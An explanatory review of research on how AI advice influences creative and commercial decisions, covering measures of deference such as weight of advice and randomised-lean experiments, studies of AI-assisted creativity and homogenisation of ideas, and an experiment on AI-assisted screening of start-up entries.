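# How AI Advice Shapes Creative and Commercial Decisions, and What It Does to Trust and Human Agency

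## What counts as deferring to an AI, and how is it measured?

AI advice is a suggestion, ranking, argument or draft that an artificial intelligence system gives someone who has a decision to make. Novelists ask for it when they can't finish a chapter, and shop owners when they have to set a price. Much of it comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions, write drafts and argue in ordinary language. Some comes from AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

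The influence of AI advice on creative and commercial decisions is hard to study because these decisions can have more than one defensible answer. Two competent art directors can look at the same pair of book covers and choose differently without either making a mistake. Such a decision is a judgement call, and the decider's values, taste or assumptions settle it. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a research article from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the choices that matter. Checking that assumption requires an account of what it would look like if the AI had made those choices instead.

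### The stages of a decision

A decision about a piece of work usually happens in stages: setting the aim, producing options, selecting, revising and approving. Suppose an art director at a small publisher needs a cover for a crime novel. The art director asks an LLM to write the brief, which calls for a dark city street and a title that stays legible at thumbnail size. An image generator produces thirty covers from the brief. The art director pastes six of them into a chat and asks which is strongest, and the model ranks them and argues for number four. It then suggests revising the cover with a heavier typeface and a colder blue. Finally, someone has to approve the file before it goes to the printer, and a publisher in a hurry could let an agent check it against the brief and send it off.

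A person can control one stage of a decision after an earlier stage has already narrowed the options. The art director chooses freely among thirty covers, but all thirty show a dark street because the brief specified one, so a pale, empty landscape was never an option. Anyone who studies only the selecting stage will miss this and conclude that the art director was in charge.

People already divide work with AI along these lines. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. That division may work well in software, but it is less comfortable for a book cover, where the "how" includes the typeface and the blue, which are much of what the reader sees. In a marketplace experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic went further and handed agents the approval stage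 too. The agents posted goods for sale, made offers and closed deals on people's behalf without asking them to sign off, and in one of the four runs the goods were actually exchanged.

### Reliance, overreliance and deference

Reliance means using an AI's output in a decision. It is a behaviour, so an art director who adopts a heavier typeface suggested by an AI has relied on the AI, whatever they thought of the suggestion.

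Researchers usually want to know whether the reliance was justified, so they compare the decision with a ground truth, an independently known right answer. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is overriding right advice, and appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that these definitions all assume the decision has a ground truth.

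Overreliance is easy to count when a question has a correct answer. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, so anyone who adopted the advice had overrelied on it. People with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it, were correct about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident. Because the advice was wrong by design, these results show how readily people follow bad advice, but not how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

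Researchers can also create a correct answer for a decision that normally has none, such as which fitness tracker to buy, where a shopper may simply prefer a more expensive model. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which people made everyday choices of this kind. The researchers gave each scenario constraints and four options. They designed one option to be the best under those constraints and made the other three recognisably worse, for instance a product that does not exist or one that locks the buyer into a subscription, so they could score every choice.

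Sales come close to providing a ground truth for some commercial decisions. An advertiser can show two versions of an advertisement to random halves of an audience and see which one draws more clicks. But the test only measures success at an aim someone has already chosen, and whether to pursue clicks, margin or a reputation for restraint is a judgement call. For the crime novel, even a test like this is missing, because only one cover goes on the book and nobody learns what the other twenty-nine would have sold.

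Most of what happens to the cover should therefore be called deference rather than overreliance. Deference means letting the AI's preference settle a decision that the person was free to make otherwise, whether or not that is a mistake. A publisher who does not care about typefaces loses nothing by taking the one the AI prefers, and saves an afternoon. Deference matters more when the publisher is paying the art director for taste, or when the art director believes the cover reflects their own taste.

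### The older research

Research on machine advice developed around problems with right answers, and its vocabulary reflects this. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that forecast outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and showed that simple statistical formulas beat human judges. In a later analysis of 136 studies, the formulas were 10% more accurate on average. The experts they outperformed were sceptical.

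Engineers, meanwhile, were handing whole tasks to machines. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, that automating most of a job creates new and severe problems for the remaining operator. The operator keeps only the tasks the designers could not automate and spends exhausting hours monitoring. The operator also gets no regular practice in the skills a rare emergency will demand, and so needs more training than before.

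The idea of automation bias came from aviation. It is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. It leads to errors of commission, where someone acts on a bad prompt, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no prompt came. A writer with a spell-checker can make the first kind by accepting a "correction" of a word that was fine, and the second by leaving a misspelling that the program did not flag. What people say about their use of a machine can be a poor guide to what they do. In one experiment, conducted long before chatbots, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut off an engine did so, yet the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never respond that way and would only have reduced the power to idle.

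*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the opposite failure its name. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases with feedback, seeing the model's results, their own, or both, while others saw no results. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten further cases, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if it had just outperformed the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

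"Algorithm aversion" has since come to mean a general tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. The original experiments support a narrower claim, that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make errors. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) notes that participants in the control groups chose the model more often than they chose a human when they had not seen how either performed. Many later papers nonetheless cited the experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms.

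### Weight of advice

An all-or-nothing choice between oneself and a machine is a blunt instrument, because most people who take advice take some of it. Logg and colleagues used a finer one. In the judge-advisor set-up, which dates from the 1990s, a person makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a second estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

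weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a designer plans to price a limited-edition print at 40, the AI suggests 60, and the designer settles on 55. The advice was 20 above the first estimate and the designer moved 15 toward it, so the weight given to the advice is 15/20, or 0.75. The weight would have been 0 if the designer had stayed at 40, and 1 if the designer had adopted 60.

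Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If a designer's first estimate is 40 and the AI's is 60, moving to 65 scores 1.25, while reacting against the advice and dropping to 35 scores −0.25. Logg and colleagues change such scores to 1 and 0, respectively. If the AI's estimate is also 40, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined, even though the agreement may have considerably increased the designer's confidence.

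When an estimate has a true value, the weight can be compared with a benchmark. A person who receives advice from one randomly chosen other person should generally average the two judgements, which is a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice, which makes them less accurate. The print has no such benchmark because it has no right price. The weight can still be calculated, since the formula doesn't require a right price, but it measures only reliance, so 0.75 can't be judged too high or too low.

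Logg and colleagues used the measure to compare sources of advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound off the true weight. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the researchers attributed the figure to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people. They also found this effect, which they called algorithm appreciation, in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. Researchers they asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

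The apparent conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues comes partly from what each team compared. Logg and colleagues compared a machine adviser with a human adviser, while Dietvorst and colleagues often compared the machine with the participant's own judgement, which people overvalue relative to almost any alternative. Appreciation of the machine's advice shrank when Logg and colleagues offered that choice too, and it was also weaker among forecasting experts.

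The measure has two practical weaknesses for creative and commercial work. First, it requires an estimate that the person made before hearing the AI's advice. A designer who opens a chat and asks what to charge has no such estimate, so the weight is undefined even though the AI's influence could be total. Asking for an estimate first makes the weight calculable but changes the behaviour under study, because a designer who has committed to a price of 40 is no longer in the position of one who never thought about it. Second, the measure requires a scale. It can't be applied to a choice between a dark street and a pale landscape, because there is no numerical distance between them.

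### Randomising the lean

For choices between unlike things, researchers can measure deference using the AI's lean, which is the option it favours on a judgement call. Watching people use an AI does not show how the lean affects their choices. If a model always favours the illustrated cover over the photographic one, and most art directors pick the illustrated one, they may have followed the model or they may just like illustrations. The lean also varies too little on its own to separate these explanations. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports a check in which an agent with no assigned preference made the same five analytical choices in 91% of runs.

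For each participant and each decision, the researcher randomly assigns the AI's lean, which is the one of two defensible options it will argue for. Because the assignment doesn't depend on the participant's taste, the group advised to choose option A and the group advised to choose option B should differ only in what the AI told them, apart from chance differences. The gap between the groups in the share choosing option A is the effect of the lean. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a diagram of this logic.

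Suppose people follow the AI's lean a share f of the time. Then a share f choose A when the AI leans towards A, and a share 1 − f choose A when it leans towards B. The effect is the difference between these shares, f − (1 − f), or 2f − 1. People who ignore the AI will still match its randomly assigned lean half the time, so f = 0.5 gives an effect of zero, and only f = 1 gives an effect of 100 percentage points. Herdagdelen and colleagues used this design in a trial with 50 professional analysts, who went with the lean on 86% of analytical decisions, an effect of 72 points.

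The 86% figure is the share of decisions that matched the AI's advice, not the share that the AI changed. A coin flip determined which option the AI recommended. In 72 of every 100 decisions, the person would have chosen whichever option the AI recommended. In the other 28, the person would have made the same choice regardless, and the advice matched that choice by chance in half of them, or 14, which brings the total to 86. This assumes that nobody picks an option just to spite the AI. If some people do, 72 is the number of decisions in which people would follow the AI minus the number in which they would defy it.

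Both ways of calculating the AI's effect give the same result even if one option is more popular to begin with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of art directors choose the illustrated cover when the AI argues for it, and 40% still choose it when the AI argues for the photograph. The difference is 50 points. Art directors followed the AI 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, an average of 75%. That is 25 points above 50%, and doubling it also gives an effect of 50 points.

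Like the weight of advice, the result doesn't show whether people should have followed the AI. It also covers only the options the researcher included. If an AI left the pale landscape out of the brief, it influenced the choice before the coin toss, and the experiment misses that influence. The experiment also presents the AI's preference together with its arguments, so a large effect might come from good arguments or merely from the AI stating a preference.

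### Persuaded, or going along

Both measures share that last ambiguity. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, defines persuasion as a model's capability to convince users directly to adopt beliefs or take actions. The designer who moved from 40 to 55 took an action, but may have done so because the AI's remarks about comparable prints convinced them, because they were tired, or because they did not want to argue.

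A number can influence people's estimates even without an argument to support it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents' estimates moved towards those prices as strongly as undergraduates' estimates did. The students admitted the influence, while the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, largely denied it and credited the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. An asking price contains no reasons, so a weight of advice well above zero is poor evidence that anyone was persuaded.

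In principle, researchers can distinguish people whom an AI persuaded from people who just went along with it. An art director who was persuaded should pick the same cover again a month later without the AI, and should be able to explain what is wrong with the alternative. One who went along may do neither. A single choice made while using the AI doesn't show which of the two happened.

The difference between being persuaded by an AI and going along with it may matter less than it seems, even though someone who was persuaded at least has reasons for the choice. In a randomised-lean experiment, a coin flip decides which option the AI favours, and the AI makes an honest case for it. If a good argument for either the street or the landscape would have convinced the art director, their reasons are sincere, but the coin flip still determined the cover. Herdagdelen and colleagues make this point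 about their analysts: "whether they were persuaded or went along", the assigned preference settled most of the analysis.

### Trust, control and the feeling of having decided

Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on an AI or on another person, and researchers measure it by asking. Dietvorst and colleagues measured it separately from reliance, which is a behaviour. Participants rated their confidence in the model from 1 to 5, and separately chose whose forecasts would earn them money. People can rely on an AI without trusting it, as a copywriter might when using its slogan with an hour to the deadline. They can also endorse an adviser and then ignore the advice because, as Logg and colleagues note from earlier work, they stay attached to an intuition even while recognising that another judgement is more likely to be right.

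Control also differs from felt agency. Control is how far a person's choices determine the result, while felt agency is their sense of having directed the process and made the decisions. The art director who chose from the thirty covers may have had high felt agency, because choosing one is a decision and feels like one, but they had almost no control over whether the cover showed a dark street.

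*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. This finding is about use rather than how people felt, but it suggests that a token adjustment, such as slightly changing a shade of blue, might be enough to make someone accept a result that is otherwise the machine's.

Ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. It differs from legal authorship, since an illustrator can sign away every right to a cover and still regard it as theirs. It also differs from control, a point Turner draws from the analysts' trial, where about half of those surveyed rated the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's. A questionnaire can measure this feeling, but finding out who settled the matter takes something like the coin flip, because a person who saw only one side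 of the argument can't know what they would have chosen after hearing the other.

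## Does AI help make creative work better, and does it make it more alike?

The weight of advice and the randomised lean show how far an AI moves a decision, but they don't measure whether the work gets better. To judge that, researchers usually ask people to rate how creative a story or product idea is. AI help can improve each piece while making the pieces more alike (homogenisation), so researchers also compare work by different people.

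Researchers score creativity for each piece and diversity for a whole set. To calculate diversity, they often use an embedding model, which is software that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts that resemble each other in meaning or style get similar lists, and the diversity of a set of stories is the average distance between their lists.

### The average effects

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It converted every result into Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread within the groups, adjusted slightly for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.27 means the average member of the higher-scoring group outscores about 61% of the other group.

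| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, against people alone | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 | 100 results from 21 studies |
| Creativity of people with AI, against people alone | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 21 results from 12 studies |
| Diversity of ideas from people with AI, against people alone | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 | 6 results from 4 studies |

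On average, AI working alone did about as well as people, but the results differed greatly between tasks. AI did better at thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick (g = 0.86), and people did better at creative writing (g = −0.72). The pattern of results also suggested that studies favourable to AI were missing from the published record. A standard correction, which estimates the missing studies and adds them in, moves the overall difference to 0.36 in AI's favour.

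People with AI did slightly better than people without it. The result is fragile because leaving out any one of certain studies makes the interval include zero. Laypeople gained the most (g = 0.65), while academics and business people gained roughly nothing. The gain was large for product ideas (0.74) and close to zero for creative writing (0.05), so a professional novelist has little reason to expect the average benefit.

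The fall in diversity is about three times as large as the gain in creativity, but there is much less evidence for it, with only 1,017 participants. Without one outlier among the six experiments, the effect shrinks to −0.66, which is still a substantial loss.

Most of the models are now old. GPT-4 accounts for 37 of the 127 results in the database and GPT-3.5 for another 25, and the rest include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bard and small open models such as Alpaca. Holzner and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Their comparison of AI alone with people is probably the most out of date, because GPT-4 already did better on it than the other models. It's harder to guess how newer models would change the gain from collaboration, because people gained more from working with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4.

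In a later experiment, *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people, mostly economics students in Italy, to write about what they would create if they could do it with their thoughts alone. A randomly chosen group had access to ChatGPT. Independent raters scored the texts from 1 to 10, and access raised the score by about 0.3 points after adjustment for text length and personal characteristics. That is a little under a quarter of the typical spread between texts, close to the pooled 0.27.

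Students who had access to ChatGPT but never typed a query did no better than those without access. Among those who used it, scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. Students chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the peak at eight may partly reflect differences between the students, since someone who sends fifteen queries in fifteen minutes may be stuck.

Atzori and colleagues also gave everyone a test of creative ability, in which they named words as unrelated to each other as possible. The test predicted how well people's texts scored when they wrote without AI, but not when they wrote with it, which suggests that AI made up for some differences in ability.

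### How individual gain produces collective sameness

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published the first clear demonstration that AI help can make creative work both better and more alike. They ran a story-writing experiment with 293 participants, some of whom received story ideas from GPT-4. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* that the ideas improved the rated creativity of individual stories but made different writers' stories more similar. The AI supplied only ideas, so the similarity arose without anyone pasting in its prose.

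The similarity likely arises because a language model produces text that is probable given the request, and people with the same task tend to make similar requests. Ten publishers who each ask the same model for a crime novel cover may all get a dark street. Each may be pleased with it, and it may be better than what some of them would have thought of.

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked for hypotheses about why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars, another that a massive cloud is drifting past, and a third that aliens are draining the stars' energy. Three answers from an AI involved a drifting sheet of dark matter, a drifting sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.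 Any one of these is a decent answer.

The same researchers worked out how diversity should change as more people adopt the same AI. Suppose a share x of a population uses it. Pick two people at random, and the chance that neither uses it is (1 − x)², the chance that both do is x², and the chance that exactly one does is 2x(1 − x). The diversity of the whole population is therefore

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_H + x² · D_A + 2x(1 − x) · D_HA

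where D_H is the average difference between two unaided pieces, D_A the average difference between two aided pieces, and D_HA the average difference between an unaided piece and an aided one.

For example, suppose unaided people choose evenly among 20 ideas, and a pair of people scores 0 if they have the same idea and 1 if they don't. Two unaided people have the same idea one time in 20, so their average score, D_H, is 0.95. Now suppose the AI offers one of those ideas 60% of the time and four others 10% of the time each, and its users always take what it offers. Two users have the same idea with probability 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40, so D_A is 0.60. A user and a non-user still have the same idea one time in 20, so D_HA is 0.95.

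Diversity falls from 0.95 to about 0.86 when half the population uses the AI, and then to 0.60 when everyone does. Most of the loss comes in the second half of adoption because the AI makes two people's work match only if both use it. An early adopter could therefore see plenty of variety and wrongly conclude that the AI does no harm.

The formula also allows the opposite effect. If people never think of the AI's five ideas on their own, D_HA rises to 1, and diversity at 10% adoption is about 0.956, slightly higher than with no AI. Diversity still falls to 0.60 when everyone uses the AI.

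Nguyen and colleagues collected real stories and hypotheses and found that as more people used AI, quality generally rose and diversity generally fell, most steeply when users copied the AI's answer. They simulated the adoption rates by mixing work from separate groups, so the results describe what would happen if different shares of people used the AI in these ways, but not how people in a real market would react to each other's work.

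Mikeda (2026) argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that users fail to steer away from a model's clustered answers because routine AI use gives them a lot of practice at prompting and polishing, but very little at asking whether someone else would have ended up with the same thing. They often start from a generic goal, accept a good first suggestion and stop exploring. They can check whether a text reads well, but the interface doesn't show whether many other people have received something similar. Mikeda did not test this theory, though it fits the fact that each user can have good reasons to be satisfied.

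Mikeda compares the result to a social dilemma, in which each person acts sensibly but together they use up something they share. How much the loss of variety matters depends on who needs it. A company that asks fifty employees for product ideas is directly worse off if they all suggest the same three, whereas a person writing a birthday poem loses nothing if other people's poems are similar.

### The writing-chain experiment

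If AI raises quality and people supply variety, dividing the work between them might preserve both. Li and colleagues tested this by passing each story through a chain of six stages: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. The person or AI at each stage saw the writing prompt and the material from the previous stage. Each complete chain produced a draft and two revisions, and the instruction throughout was to make the story as creative as possible.

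Six different people handled the six stages in the all-human chains, and six separate instances of GPT-4 Turbo, with no shared memory, handled them in the all-AI chains. In four other kinds of chain, people had a single role (planning, writing, reviewing or revising) and the AI did the rest. The researchers removed contributions that seemed to come from AI or another outside source, which left 427 versions of stories from 153 chains, with 333 human participants. Another 227 people rated the versions for creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written what.

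The all-AI stories scored 5.10 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. The human stories were more diverse, and that gap was much wider. For one prompt, two AI chains both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Two human chains with the same prompt wrote about an AI's happy awakening and about scientists who were afraid of an AI.

In the table below, the figures for one-human chains are for the final version of the story, and those for all-human and all-AI chains are the overall scores from the first part of the experiment.

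| Who did the work | Diversity | Change from draft to final version |
|---|---|---|
| People at every stage | 0.53 | −0.11 |
| AI at every stage | 0.19 | +0.02 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 | slight rise |
| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 | +0.23 |

Planning and revising added the most variety, and reviewing added almost none. Average creativity in the one-human chains ranged from 4.54 when people revised to 5.33 when they reviewed. Enjoyment differed less, though people enjoyed reviewing less than writing. The other roles were about equally enjoyable.

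To find out why the human contributions fared so differently, the researchers had another AI model label what happened to each story element in the all-human and all-AI chains. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the operations were paraphrases and another 10% added detail. People more often dropped an element (14%) or turned it into something else (8%).

A human plan lasts because an AI that receives one mostly keeps its characters and events and changes the wording. An unusual premise therefore survives, and the AI adds the polish that raters like. A person who writes the draft has to start from an AI's premise. Those drafts were about as varied as the ones from human plans, but they lost nearly twice as much of their variety when the AI revised them, probably because more of that variety was in the phrasing. Reviewers had the least influence because the AI revisers mostly didn't follow their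 suggestions.

By contrast, a person who revises starts with an AI draft that raters already like and cuts or changes parts of it. No AI rewrites the text after the last revision, so the person's changes stay in and variety rises sharply. The weaknesses of an amateur's prose also stay in, and they pull the creativity rating down towards the all-human level.

Li and colleagues conclude that planning is the best all-round role for a person, but the evidence on creativity is weaker than that suggests. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, the only one-human chains that differed reliably from the all-human or all-AI chains were those with human reviewers, which were more creative than the all-human chains. The low score for human revision could be due to chance. Chains with human planners were not reliably less creative than the all-AI chains or more creative than the all-human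 chains. With about 24 chains of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The comparison between planning and revising is also uneven, because every chain had one planning stage and two revising stages. A chain with human revisers therefore contained twice as many human contributions as one with a human planner, which may explain some of the extra variety.

The best role also depends on how much one values diversity relative to creativity. The researchers put the two on a common scale and calculated which role scores highest as the weight on diversity increases. Reviewing scores highest when diversity counts for less than about 20% of the total, planning between 20% and 50%, and revising above 50%. Having people write the draft never scores highest. The weight is a judgement call, and a greetings-card company and a literary magazine would set it differently.

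### What the scores miss

Ordinary readers rated these stories, which is reasonable for work that ordinary readers will buy. But expert judges can disagree with them, and Li and colleagues note earlier research in which stories by expert writers still scored higher than AI stories. The writers in Li and colleagues' own study were amateurs, each with about 15 minutes to work on one stage of a story that belonged to nobody, so the gap between 5.10 and 4.35 is weak evidence of how GPT-4 Turbo compares with a novelist. Raters also tended to give longer stories higher marks, which the researchers had to correct for.

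Distance between texts is an even rougher measure. Paraphrasing a story increases its distance from other stories without changing its plot, which is probably why diversity rose slightly in the all-AI chains. Straying from the task also increases the distance. In one human chain, a draft ignored the prompt and described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first experience of being awake, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. The diversity score can't distinguish the off-task draft from a good original idea, so some of the variety in human work may come from drafts that simply missed the task.

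There is also no standard way to measure the distance, so in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) chose eleven measures in advance, seven based on embedding models and four on word overlap. In one trial, 200 people each wrote a short story, and in another, 400 people each wrote a pitch for a digital camera. A random half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked.

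Work done with AI help was significantly more alike on 19 of 28 embedding tests. In the story trial, however, the difference in word overlap had almost disappeared by the time people submitted their work. They had changed the AI's wording enough to make it look varied, but the stories were still more alike in style or substance, which a count of shared words alone would have missed.

The trials also suggest that experiments in which people use AI text unedited exaggerate how much AI makes writing alike. On the embedding measures, the AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the versions people submitted. Many of the draft stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. Editing recovered much of the lost variety, but not all of it.

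### Can AI widen the range of ideas?

Nguyen and colleagues found that when the AI suggested ideas and people wrote them up, the hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less diverse. When people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote them up, diversity was lower in both tasks.

This seems to contradict the writing-chain experiment, where the useful ideas came from people. But in both results, variety survives best when a person writes the final text. That agreement may come partly from how embeddings work. People's phrasing varies more than an AI's, so text written by a person will tend to score as more diverse, even if the underlying idea came from the AI. Someone who wants fifty different product concepts, and doesn't care how they are worded, should be cautious about relying on either result.

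In most of the arrangements that Nguyen and colleagues tried, diversity was also higher when the AI drew on five models and a range of invented personas than when everyone used a single model. Diversity sometimes peaked at partial adoption, as the formula predicts when an AI brings in ideas that people wouldn't have had.

Swansea University's press release *Can AI make us more creative?* (2025) describes a study in which more than 800 people designed virtual cars with the help of an AI that showed them galleries of varied designs, some "deliberately imperfect". According to Sean Walton, who led the study, people responded best to galleries with a wide variety of ideas, including bad ones, because these stopped them from fixating on an early design.

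The study itself, *From Metrics to Meaning* by Walton, Evans and colleagues, supports a more modest claim. The AI was an evolutionary algorithm, not a language model, and it made new designs by combining and mutating existing ones. The goal was to build a simple two-dimensional car that would travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. The data are from August and September 2022.

A method called MAP-Elites filled three of the galleries. It sorted the cars by a feature such as average wheel size, divided the range into 12 bins and displayed the best car found so far in each. A poor car, such as one with tiny wheels, could appear if the others in its bin were worse. A fourth gallery showed random past designs for comparison.

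The figure of 800 refers to 808 sessions, and one person could account for several. In half of them, the user gave the algorithm no input. In sessions where the user opened a gallery, the best car improved on the best starting design by an average of 373%, compared with 197% in the others. But the gallery sessions also lasted more than twice as long, and users chose whether to open one. People who enjoyed the game may have both opened more galleries and played longer.

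Walton and colleagues then ran a laboratory study in which 12 engineering students all had the same number of rounds. Time spent in the galleries was no longer significantly related to how much the cars improved, although 12 people are too few to rule out a relationship. Both studies measured distance travelled, which can be judged objectively, so neither can show whether different people's cars became more varied. However, one student described picking poorly performing designs on purpose to try out new ideas, which hints at wider exploration.

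The better evidence that people can resist homogenisation comes from trials that paid them to be original. Jo and Raghavan told some participants that they were competing to stand out and would earn a bonus for originality, and told others that their bonus depended on technical quality. Among people with AI help, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more diverse on six of seven embedding measures. In the smaller trial, which used stories, the effect was mostly in the same direction but not significant. Only the originality bonus was limited to the top quarter, so competition may explain some of the effect.

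People working for the originality bonus kept using the AI but copied less of its text. Their work scored somewhat lower on technical quality and was still less diverse than the work of people writing alone. People with the most experience using AI for writing tended to keep more of its text, and their work was more alike.

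## How does AI advice change which ideas people select?

A varied set of ideas is of little use if the first reader rejects the good ones. AI adds to that reader's work, because a model can produce fifty business plans in an afternoon and somebody still has to decide which deserve attention. Attention was already scarce. Venture capital firms consider about 101 opportunities for each deal they close, according to research cited in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues on AI advice in screening ideas.

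Bad selection is also hard to notice. A weak idea that people accept will probably fail visibly later, but when they reject a good idea at the start, they usually never find out that it was good. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a bias that makes this second mistake more likely. Even people who say they value creative thinking tend to associate novelty with impracticality, so they rate original ideas lower. If AI help makes most ideas more alike, people with this bias may still reject the unusual ones that remain.

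Screeners usually apply both objective and subjective criteria. An objective criterion has a factual answer, such as whether the entrant has built the prototype the rules require. A subjective criterion, such as whether the idea is original, depends on the screener's opinion, so a screener who adopts the AI's view on it is deferring to the AI on a question with no factual answer.

### The MIT Solve experiment

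MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups working on social problems. Its 2024 competitions drew more than 2,200 applications, and its staff typically reject about half of all entries before outside judges see any. Lane and colleagues randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge and had 228 people screen them. They had planned for around 400, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of planned experiments.

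Of the 228 screeners, 72 counted as experts: 20 MIT Solve staff and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. They were experts in the competition, not necessarily in health care. The other 156 were community screeners, 113 of them business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 from a programme for low-income students and recent graduates who were the first in their families to attend college.

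Screeners had to decide whether each entry

1. was complete, appropriate and intelligible;
2. had reached at least the prototype stage;
3. addressed the challenge question;
4. used technology;
5. was good enough for an external reviewer to spend time on.

An entry failed if it did not meet all five criteria. MIT Solve's staff and regular screeners consider the first and last subjective and the middle three objective. None is directly about originality, though a screener could count it towards the last.

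The advice came from GPT-4, which the researchers had shown examples of MIT Solve's decisions from the previous year. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote about 200 words of reasons and gave a percentage chance that the entry met it. Anything below 75% counted as a fail. The researchers chose that threshold because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, and GPT-4 recommended 20 of the 48. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 would have recommended more entries with a lower one, so screeners who deferred to its advice were partly deferring to the researchers' choice of threshold.

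Screeners judged entries under three conditions: no advice, a bare recommendation to pass or fail the entry on each criterion, and a recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons. Each screener worked in two of these conditions, in random order, and judged 5 to 15 entries in each. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per entry. In every condition, screeners could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the condition without advice was not entirely free of AI.

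### How far the advice moved people

The main result comes from the later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). Across 3,002 screening decisions, people with AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. This appears to mean 19 percentage points, because agreement in the 2024 version was 54% without advice and 73% with a bare recommendation. A relative rise of 19% would have brought it to only about 64%.

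The two versions appear to use the same data. In the 2024 version, an average of 62.54 people screened each of the 48 entries, or 3,002 decisions in total. The versions differ mostly in what the researchers counted. In 2024 they emphasised how often people failed an entry. AI advice raised that rate by 9 percentage points (6.5 when the AI gave only a recommendation and 11.5 when it also gave reasons). In 2025 they emphasised how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement is the better measure of influence, because advice that changed many decisions in both directions could leave the failure rate unchanged.

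The 2024 version gives more detail about where the agreement rose. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's recommendation.

| What the AI recommended | No advice | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, on objective grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail, on subjective grounds | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

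Written reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected an entry on subjective grounds. Screeners who saw those reasons agreed with the rejection 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. For rejections on objective grounds, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Screeners' domain expertise did not reliably affect how much they followed the AI's rejections.

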